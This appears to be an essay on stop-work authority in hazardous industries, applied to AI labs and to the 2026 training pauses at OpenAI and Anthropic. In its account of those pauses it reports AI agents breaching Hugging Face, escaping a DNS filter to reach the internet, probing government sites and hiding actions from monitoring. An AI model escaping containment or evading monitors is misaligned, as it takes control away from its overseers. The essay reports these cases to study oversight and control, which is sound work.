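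Many important checks also require less expertise than building a model does. A SUBSAFE auditor can notice that a joint has no test record without being able to design a submarine. An AI evaluator could ask who last tried to reach the internet from the test machine, or which alerts staff closed without reading the transcripts. Predicting whether a new model will deceive people is much harder, but the developer's own experts have also had little feedback on such predictions, so their advantage in making them may be smaller than it looks.

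The nuclear industry found ways to supply rare skills for the checks that needed them. INPO borrowed experienced people, and the NRC trained inspectors and kept them at one plant long enough to learn how it worked. AI regulators could hire former developers who have sold their shares and agreed not to return to AI companies for a fixed period. This would be expensive, and a government might still struggle to match their pay.

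Leaving the work to developers would worsen regulators' shortage of expertise, because regulators learn partly by doing inspections themselves. The FAA became more dependent on Boeing's knowledge as it delegated more work to Boeing. Expertise also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will act, as the NRC's delay at Davis-Besse showed.

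## Authority to stop work and what makes people use it

People doing dangerous work can stop it in seconds, while outside evaluators and regulators may lack the power to stop it or be slow to use that power. Many hazardous industries therefore give everyone on the job the authority to stop work. Yet workers who have this authority often continue despite warnings that give them good reason to stop.

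### How a stop works

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who spots a fault pulls the andon cord. The pull is first a call for help, as LeanBlog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) explains. A lamp lights, a team leader hurries over, and the line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position at the end of a work cycle. That leaves perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to a Toyota handbook by Liker and Meier that LeanBlog (2026) summarises. If the worker and the leader fix the fault in that time, as they do with most problems, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Otherwise that section of the line halts, while small stocks of parts between sections keep the others running.

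The delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the workstations in step if the line does stop, according to a 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in LeanBlog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026).

A carrier crew can't wait for the end of a work cycle when an aircraft is seconds from the deck, so sailors stop flight operations first and explain afterwards. Many of them can notice trouble. Rochlin and colleagues found that as many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship might be listening while crews set the machinery that catches each landing aircraft. Experienced sailors did not follow every word, but they reacted almost instantly to anything outside the routine.

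US federal regulations provide for stop-work authority in offshore oil and at Department of Energy sites, which include nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The offshore rule, which dates from 2013, gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority" to stop work or refuse a task when they see an imminent danger.

| Setting | Trigger | First response | Restart | Treatment of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
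| Toyota line | Any fault, or doubt about one | A team leader comes to help, and the line halts only if the fault persists | The team leader, once the fault is under control | Managers expect workers to pull the cord |
| Carrier deck | Danger to people or aircraft | Flight operations stop at once | The officer in charge of flight operations | Superiors may criticise a wrong call but do not penalise it, and often praise a right one in public |
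| US offshore oil | Imminent risk or danger | Everyone told to stop must do so immediately | The person with ultimate authority on the facility, who records the reason in writing | The rule promises no reprisal |
| Energy Department sites | Imminent danger or another serious hazard | Work stops under the contractor's own procedure | The same procedure sets the conditions | The rule forbids reprisal, but workers must use the right responsibly |

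Stopping work is an ordinary part of the day only at Toyota. The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* warns that other companies can easily copy the cord, but that copying it alone does not bring the benefit. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs about twice a week. The reporter put the difference down to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. These are one journalist's figures for two plants, but Ford's workers very likely saw more than two problems a week.

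### The lost wrench

*The Arrogance of Optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988; later version published in a journal in 1995), a working paper on why managers should plan for failure, contains the best-known story about stopping work. A seaman on the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson told the air boss, the officer who runs flight operations, that he had lost a wrench on deck. About a dozen aircraft were in the air. A jet engine can suck in a loose tool and explode, so the air boss halted all landings, sent the aircraft to bases on land and had hundreds of people search the whole deck until they found the wrench. The next day the ship held a ceremony to commend the seaman who had reported losing it.

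Landau and Chisholm give no source for the story, but other Navy accounts make it believable. In DVIDS's *Ike's FOD program stresses importance of FOD walk down*, a chief petty officer says a lost tool could stop all flight operations and that his crew had almost had to stop them. A writer in the Navy maintenance magazine *Mech* describes recalling an aircraft because nobody could trace a tool lost the day before. The pilot was the writer's commanding officer, on his last flight before handing over command.

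The seaman had made the mistake himself, and he may have been the only person who knew about it. If his superiors had punished him, the next sailor to lose a tool would have had good reason to keep quiet. The air boss halted the landings, so the seaman only had to report what he knew, which is easier than ordering a dozen aircraft to turn away. He could do it because he expected his superior to act sensibly on the news.

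The Navy is less good at stopping when a whole ship is behind in its preparations. Rochlin and colleagues described it as a "can-do" organisation, visibly reluctant to admit that a ship is not ready until the situation is serious. A captain may find it much harder to tell an admiral that his crew needs two more weeks of training than a sailor does to halt flights because of a lost wrench.

### Deepwater Horizon

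On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP had hired from Transocean. The gas exploded and killed eleven people. Both companies already had stop-work programmes of the type that the regulator later made compulsory.

The crew was preparing to leave the well. They had pumped cement into the bottom to seal it, and were about to replace the heavy drilling mud, whose weight held back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. First they had to test the seal by lowering the pressure in the well and checking whether it rose again. They released the pressure in the drill pipe several times. It should have stayed at zero, but it kept returning and finally reached 1,400 pounds per square inch. But a second, narrower pipe called the kill line showed no flow. Someone suggested that the pressure came from mud higher up pressing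 on the fluid in the drill pipe. The supervisors accepted this, relied on the kill line and declared the test a success less than two hours before the rig caught fire.

The explanation was wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that fluid left over from an earlier step had probably blocked the kill line. It also found evidence of confirmation bias in how the crew monitored the pressure.

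The federal offshore regulator's 2011 report, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, listed the crew's failure to stop after "multiple hazards and warnings" among the contributing causes. That is accurate but doesn't explain why trained people with a right to stop kept going. Investigators from the Chemical Safety Board, an independent agency that studies industrial accidents, examined those reasons in more depth.

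One problem was that nobody had told the crew what a failed test looked like. Donald Holmstrom, who had led one of the Board's regional offices, said at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018) that procedures often didn't specify what counted as a failure. Workers also had no part in deciding what to do when a result differed from what they expected. A crew that has to interpret a strange reading late in a job, when the work is over a month behind schedule, is likely to choose the interpretation that lets it finish.

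The rig's safety programme also directed attention away from blowouts. Workers filled in cards about one another's behaviour, which mostly helped to prevent falls and similar injuries. On the day of the explosion, people aboard were celebrating a record low injury rate.

Fear played some part too. In a survey shortly before the accident, only 46.3% of participants said they could report a risky situation caused by their own actions without fear of reprisal. One worker said he had seen colleagues fired over a bad card. However, the survey question was only about people's own mistakes, and the people running the pressure test had discussed the odd reading openly. They convinced themselves that the test had passed, so they would have had no reason to stop even if they had been less afraid.

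Fear explains another accident better. In November 2012, an explosion on a Black Elk Energy platform in the Gulf of Mexico killed three workers. All 24 people aboard worked for contractors. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's (2016) review of offshore regulation, federal investigators found that the workers had not stopped the job because they thought they would be fired for doing so.

One of the Board's two criticisms of the stop-work rule that regulators introduced after Macondo was that it thought waiting for "imminent" danger was too late. Offshore crews rely on several barriers, and losing an important one should be reason to stop even if the others still hold. Under that standard, doubt about the cement seal would have been enough to stop work.

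The Board also objected to turning the authority to stop work into a duty, because managers can then blame workers after an accident for not stopping. A worker risks criticism whether or not she stops work, and may find it safest not to notice the problem. Britain and Norway impose no such duty on their offshore safety representatives, and a Norwegian representative who halts work is not liable for the company's losses. Sailors on an aircraft carrier do have a duty to stop work, which suggests that a duty can work where superiors reliably forgive mistakes.

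The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had recommended that the offshore regulator protect workers from retaliation. The recommendation specifically covered people who used stop-work authority and would have given them a way to seek redress (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2017). The Board withdrew this and related recommendations in a 3–1 vote, according to ISHN's *CSB withdraws Deepwater Horizon worker participation recommendations*.

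### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose a stop costs *C*, whether or not anything was wrong, and averts a loss *L* if something was. If the probability of harm is *p*, carrying on costs *pL* on average. Stopping is better when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C* / *L*

In words, stop when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of stopping divided by the loss averted.

The numbers in the following example are invented. An AI company runs many tests of its agents, and 2% of them are dangerous. Monitoring software gives a warning in 80% of the dangerous tests and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 tests, 20 are dangerous and 16 of those produce a warning. The other 980 are safe, but 98 of them produce a warning as well. An engineer who sees a warning is therefore looking at one of 114 such tests, of which 16 are dangerous:

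0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 14%

If the loss is 20 times the cost of a stop, stopping is worthwhile when the risk of that loss is above 1/20, or 5%. The risk after a warning is about 14%, so the engineer should stop, even though 86% of such stops will be false alarms. Over the 1,000 tests, the company pays for 114 stops and averts losses equal to the cost of 320 stops. A manager who counted only the false alarms would conclude that the policy was failing.

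When there is no warning, only 4 tests out of 886 are dangerous, a risk of less than 0.5%, and the company is right to carry on. But if the loss were 100 times the cost of a stop, the threshold would fall to 1%, below the 2% risk that every test carries before it begins. The company should then make its tests safer before running any of them.

### Why a sensible engineer stays silent

The engineer has her own costs and benefits, which differ from the company's. Suppose she loses 3 if she stops the test and nothing is wrong, because colleagues lose a day and begin to think of her as nervous. If she is right, she gains 10 in gratitude and reputation. If she says nothing, assume that nobody ever finds out what she saw. Stopping then benefits her only if

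10*p* > 3(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 3/13, or about 23%. At 14%, she expects to lose by speaking up, so she stays silent. She has judged the risk correctly and may care about safety as much as anyone. But whenever the risk lies between 5% and 23%, the company needs her to stop and gives her a reason not to.

Leaders could bring her threshold down to the company's 5% either by raising the reward for a true alarm from 10 to 57 or by cutting the penalty for a false alarm from 3 to about 0.5. Cutting the penalty is usually easier than offering such a large reward.

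Punishing silence might also make her speak. If she lost 10 whenever she kept quiet and harm followed, her threshold would fall to 13%, which is just low enough. But she could also avoid blame for ignoring a warning by making sure she never sees one, for example by leaving the monitoring to somebody else. This is the problem the Chemical Safety Board saw offshore.

More accurate warnings would help both the company and the engineer. If the software gave false warnings in 5% of safe tests instead of 10%, the chance that a flagged test was unsafe would rise to about 25%. The company would handle 65 stops instead of 114, and the engineer would find it worthwhile to speak up even if her manager treated her no differently.

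Nobody building a new AI model knows these probabilities this precisely, but the calculation still helps distinguish two failures that need different remedies. The crew at Macondo misjudged *p* and needed a clear definition of a failed test, while the workers at Black Elk feared the penalty and needed protection from it.

### What leaders can do

A leader can begin by thanking people for false alarms. In the example, of every 114 people who were right to stop a test given what they knew, 98 would turn out to have been wrong about the danger, so the leader should thank people for having a good reason to stop. The Navy does this only partly, since it praises sailors in public mainly when they are right.

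Some experimental evidence supports this. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) asked students to decide how much more money to spend on a product that was doing badly. The students were less likely to keep spending when they expected others to judge them by how they made the decision rather than how it turned out. They were also less likely to do so when they had set a minimum target beforehand and agreed to reconsider if the product missed it. This was a classroom exercise about advertising budgets, but the temptation to continue something one has already paid for is similar.

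Leaders can also discourage bad news without threatening anyone. Landau and Chisholm repeat the journalist Tom Wicker's story from the Vietnam War. His newspaper had reported that Buddhists had seized a radio station in Hue. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, telephoned the American consul there, who denied it. The consul later admitted to Wicker that the report was true, and said he could tell from the way Rusk asked that Rusk did not want it to be. A manager who asks "We're still fine to launch, aren't we?" may get an equally unreliable answer.

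Setting stopping conditions in advance, as the four evaluators did in the earlier example, spares people from arguing about them under pressure. But written conditions are often not enough. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits late in the approach, and many promise not to penalise them for it. Yet a Flight Safety Foundation project published in 2017 found that pilots carried on and landed in about 97% of such cases. Nearly all of them landed safely, so they probably learned to take the limits less seriously.

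Hospitals have had the same trouble. Ken Hillman and colleagues (2005) ran a trial in 23 Australian hospitals, some of which introduced an emergency team that any staff member could call when a patient showed written danger signs. Among patients who showed those signs and later needed intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. Leaders therefore have to check whether people act on the conditions for stopping work. If people don't, leaders have to find out what is deterring them or replace a condition that nobody believes in.

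Schedules also have to allow for time lost to stops. If a stop uses up the team's own time before a deadline, colleagues will resent whoever called it. After a 1999 fire at the Tosco refinery in California, workers told investigators that they had felt pressure not to stop work because of the effect on production. A company could keep a reserve of days and money for stops, so that no team misses its target because it stopped work. Pressure can also come from outside the organisation. Landau and Chisholm note that the US government's auditors were investigating why NASA was not launching shuttles fast enough, and cancelled the inquiry the day after Challenger broke apart.

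Finally, leaders can stop work themselves. In *Smarter Faster Better* (2016), the journalist Charles Duhigg describes how the president of a plant that Toyota ran with General Motors in California saw a worker struggling to fit a tail light. The president asked him to pull the cord to stop the line. The man was reluctant, so the president took his hand and they pulled it together. The president then apologised for not having taught the man's managers to help him do this. No trial shows how much such gestures matter. But workers at the plant had previously worked for General Motors, where stopping the line could get them fired. They had little reason to trust a new rule allowing it until they saw someone important use it.

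### Whether cheap stops invite too many

If people face no penalty for stopping work, they may do it for poor reasons, or to delay a project they dislike. In the example, an engineer who faced no penalty would gain by stopping however small the risk was. Too many false alarms can also make people respond less to real ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

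Toyota handles this by keeping the first stage of a stop very small. A team leader walks over and looks, so the company can handle thousands of pulls a week while halting the line for few of them. An AI company could copy this by letting any employee summon a second person within minutes and reserving a full halt for problems that the two of them cannot explain. Having to describe the problem also puts a small burden on the engineer, close to the 0.5 that brought her threshold into line with the company's.

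When a company does get too many false alarms, it should first check the warnings that produced them. If ten engineers stop work because of the same faulty monitor, the company should repair the monitor. Managers can still review individual decisions, as superiors do on an aircraft carrier, and speak to someone who keeps stopping work without a reason. The evidence so far from cockpits, hospitals and oil platforms suggests that people stop work too rarely, so a company that has just introduced stop-work authority should worry more about people staying silent than about false alarms.

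### An andon cord for a training run

Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, made readiness to stop central to his 2023 essay on "carefully bootstrapped alignment". He argued that each time a company increases a system's abilities, the people in charge have to ask whether the next version is safe to run, and halting indefinitely has to be a real possibility. Even if they can confidently rule out one kind of failure, they still have to consider the others. A new system might escape control, start improving itself without anyone noticing, or do harm through the combined effect of millions of users.

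Arnold wanted everyone with power over the project, including the engineers, to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs. Without that readiness, he thought, the plan amounted to building the dangerous system and causing a catastrophe. This claim is stronger than his argument supports, since an unprepared company might be lucky or its system might turn out to be safe. It is still a fair criticism of any company that calls its plan careful but has never worked out how it would stop.

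Arnold's most practical point is that staff with nothing to do after a halt look to their manager for direction just when she needs time to think. If they fear losing their jobs, they will press her to restart. Arnold had seen managers put off decisions they knew to be right because the conversations would be awkward. A company could reduce this pressure by deciding beforehand what each team will do while work is stopped, such as reading transcripts or repairing test environments, and by promising that nobody will lose their job because of the halt.

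For shorter stops, a training run already has something like Toyota's fixed position. The software regularly saves a copy of the model, and engineers can restart from that copy with little lost. An engineer who sees something odd in the training curve could call a named colleague while the run continues to the next save, where it would halt unless they had found the cause. Suppose the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, so that an hour's halt wastes $200,000. By the rule above, that is worth paying to avert a $20 million loss that has more than a 1% chance of happening.

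When agents may have reached the outside world, waiting for the next save is too slow. The team then needs the carrier's version, a single command that cuts every connection and freezes the agents at once, while keeping the records investigators will want. The command has to reach every copy of the model, including those other teams are testing or using. Staff should practise using it, because otherwise they may discover during an emergency that it misses some machines.

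Anyone who might see a problem should be able to give the command to stop work, including evaluators, security staff and outside assessors. Software should be able to trigger it too, since nobody can watch thousands of agents at once. Each use should send other teams an alert and a request to report what they have seen, so that separate sightings, like those of the message board at OpenAI, reach the same people.

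Someone who is not responsible for the schedule should decide whether to restart, after hearing from whoever called the stop. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for disproving a severe alert is a useful deadline, although some behaviour will take days to understand. If the fault may have affected what the model learned, engineers should go back to a copy saved before the fault began. That could throw away weeks of work, so managers need to accept the possibility before the run starts. Management should still decide whether to halt work for months, a decision several AI companies had to make in 2026.

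## How AI developers paused work in 2026

A pause is a decision by management to suspend training, testing or release. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused work several times in 2026. Most pauses followed an incident, and in every known case managers made the decision, not the people running the work.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What carried on | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Its agents' breach of Hugging Face | Top models that could run code or reach the internet in research clusters | Other research | Workloads resumed one at a time |
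| OpenAI, August | The same breach, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run | Smaller runs and tests, once the two weeks were over | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, July and August | Break-ins during its own evaluations | Cyber evaluations; riskier reinforcement learning | Other training | The training pause lasted several weeks |
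| OpenAI, September | An agent's escape to the internet during training | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its top models | Public products | Work resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, late September | Poor results in safety tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models | OpenAI dropped the planned release |
| Anthropic, November | None, according to the company | Pre-training of its next model; general release of new frontier models | Existing products and safety research | January at the earliest for pre-training |

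### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face breach

In a post about securing its research environments, OpenAI says that immediately after the breach it paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then examined each research workload separately to decide whether it could resume. Some workloads needed further changes before they could.

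On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and expand monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that some smaller training runs had resumed by then, but the largest planned run had not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused both because of the breach and because early evidence suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety policy.

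OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It had said it first wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment", but this phrase doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. Unless OpenAI had a stricter definition internally, its staff had to decide that while an expensive run was on hold. The crew at Macondo had a similar problem with their pressure test.

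### Eleven days in September

Just over three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and contacted an outside chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown system then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

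This was the closest thing that year to a public test of whether staff could stop a run themselves. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for disproving a severe alert already applied, and this alert counted as severe, someone should have stopped the run by hand about two hours sooner.

OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running an existing model. Many headlines shortened this to a pause in training, but "with tool-use" may apply to all three activities. In that case, the pause would not have covered pre-training, which normally involves no tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's later statement that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference. The statement does not mention pre-training, which supports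 the narrower reading.

News reports also disagree about the trigger. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The dates fit OpenAI's account better, because the company says it resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause would have started on the day of the escape. The other incidents may still have influenced how much work it stopped.

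Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Testing the environments was far better than assuming that the repairs had worked. But OpenAI concluded only that agents had no route to the internet they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", which does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit.

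OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI therefore both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them.

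### The release OpenAI dropped

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests. The decision came on the eve of DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, when cancelling a launch would be especially awkward.

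KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. If that is right, this is the best example from 2026 of staff successfully challenging a release. It would help to know how they did it, for example whether one evaluator's report was enough or many people had to argue for weeks.

OpenAI kept working on the series after shelving the release. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that in November OpenAI published measurements of its models up to GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model.

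### Anthropic's earlier holds

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July while it searched its old records for escapes. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that it paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the software settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. The rest of its training continued, much as Toyota can halt one section of a production line while the others keep moving.

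In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. That hold was much longer than the six-week delay the company announced in November, but it attracted much less attention.

### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model from November to at least January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a model) from theft. He promised to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*). Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

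Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports that the first group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models, and that the second included senior technical leaders. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

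Amodei thinks earlier proposals for a pause lacked such a use for the time. In his September essay, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers had dangerous behaviour to study.

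Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay. If so, it was preventive in that nothing had just gone wrong at Anthropic. But in September he had urged every company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, so OpenAI's accident probably influenced the decision to delay. Learning from another organisation's failure is good HRO practice, and US airlines failed to do it before the 1974 crash near Dulles.

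### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced an experimental speed limit. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human involvement. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

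A fixed wait slows a fast process much more than a slow one. Suppose each model helps to build the next, building one takes *T* days and the wait is *w* days, so each generation takes *T* + *w* days. If *T* is 180, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI cut *T* to 10 days, the same wait would lengthen it by 140%. However small *T* became, there could be no more than 365/*w* generations a year, which is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90.

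The wait does not limit how much each generation improves on the last, and during those two weeks the company can keep using older models to improve its next one. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. A project to make a model more reliable, for example, could easily count as both safety and capability research.

### What the companies had promised in writing

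Anthropic made its commitment to pause in 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy and pledged not to release certain models until it had safety measures that could constrain them. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* noted in 2025 that the policy was voluntary and that Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying.

Anthropic had also begun to loosen its promises. In 2023 it had promised to define the safety requirements for each risk level before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had abandoned part of this promise by May 2025, when it released a model under its third level of protection without publishing the detailed warning signs for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define the abilities that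 would trigger the fourth level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Mentat, a site that summarises news stories, Anthropic would also have to judge the risk "material" before pausing.

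The policy therefore requires the least of Anthropic when its competitors are closest. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have the lead that would oblige it to pause. It delayed pre-training in November anyway, which suggests its managers were willing to do more than the policy required. But they could have cancelled the delay without breaking the policy, and their successors may be less willing to go beyond it.

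Amodei has made a broader promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build it safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. Without a stated test, the promise depends on executives changing their minds about their own company's purpose.

OpenAI's August pause followed its written policy more closely. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models that reach "Critical". When Astra appeared to be approaching "Critical", OpenAI paused its largest run while it strengthened its safeguards. Again, the company itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

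### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the standards increased the computing needed during development by 20%. Amodei also called Anthropic's delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though neither company appears to have given a dollar figure.

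The lost time is easier to estimate. Amodei puts America's lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, so six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. Six weeks is almost half the lead over an American rival three months behind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would bring as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025.

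These figures probably overstate what Anthropic lost, because researchers can keep improving the design and data during a delay before pre-training, and the company can use the idle chips for something else. But Google was not slowing down. Freedom Bunker counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

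Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Learning, lateness and publicity

There is some evidence that the companies learned during the year. OpenAI began its September pause on the day of the escape, whereas in July it had taken about a week to realise that its agents were responsible for the breach. It also stopped more work than in July and tested its repairs by attacking them. Barkett and colleagues proposed a test for whether a change to a safety policy reflects learning or normalisation. By that test, Anthropic's November delay looks like learning because it made safety standards stricter, but its February rewrite looks like normalisation because it made pausing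 depend on competitors.

Critics who think the pauses were too small and too late can point out that an agent got out of OpenAI's environments in September, after the company had spent part of the summer hardening them. They can also cite Amodei, who wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is about 12% of one year. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best safety practices are badly inadequate, so persuading other companies to copy them would not be enough.

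Others see the delay as publicity. Tech Trenches notes that no outsider saw the original November date, and that Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. But the company had already disclosed it on 26 October, among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share sale. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. If the main aim had been to sell shares, advertising the delay before the sale would have made more sense. The METR staff now working inside Anthropic could perhaps settle the matter by confirming when pre-training starts.

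The opposite complaint is that pausing sets a company back and achieves nothing, because a less careful rival will build the same system. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company. Amodei partly accepts it in his November essay, where he calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The objection is weaker against a delay of a few weeks, particularly if the company uses the time to stop a rival stealing its model.

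On any of these readings, we still don't know whether an engineer at either company could have halted the work. Small stops by staff would rarely reach the news, so there may have been many or none. The pauses show that executives will sometimes accept a delay, which should make engineers less afraid to ask for one, but an engineer may still lack the authority to stop a run and may still be blamed for a false alarm.

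### The case for shared limits

Competition gives each company a reason to continue even when all of them would prefer to slow down. Suppose, with invented values, that there are two companies and each values the added safety from either one's pause at 4. If only one pauses, it loses customers worth 6 to the other, so it gets 4 − 6 = −2 and its rival gets 4 + 6 = 10. If both pause, each gets 4 + 4 = 8, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each company does better by continuing whether or not the other pauses, so neither pauses.

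Anthropic delayed its model while Google kept releasing new ones, so Anthropic must have valued a delay differently. One reason may be that protecting the weights from theft also protects the company's most valuable property. Companies are less likely to pause alone when most of the benefit goes to others, and in those cases they need a rule that also binds their rivals.

Anthropic called for a coordinated brake on development in June, shortly after raising $65 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited nuclear diplomacy as proof that bitter rivals can agree to limit a technology (Quartz, 2026). In September Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition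 law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, whatever the motive.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal on 22 November. He suggested that developers agree on a capability level and promise not to exceed it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He wanted developers to agree on limits soon because AI might bring major advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

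Pachocki would set the limit partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability for each next token, a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores on a sample of its own code. A lower score is better. The last column converts each score to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token. This is *e* to the power of minus the score, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

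| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Small improvements in prediction can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Pachocki does not know what abilities will appear in the last range, which makes it hard to choose a safe limit. He also acknowledges that companies' scores are not directly comparable because they use different data, and that teaching a model to reason step by step can make it more capable without lowering its perplexity.

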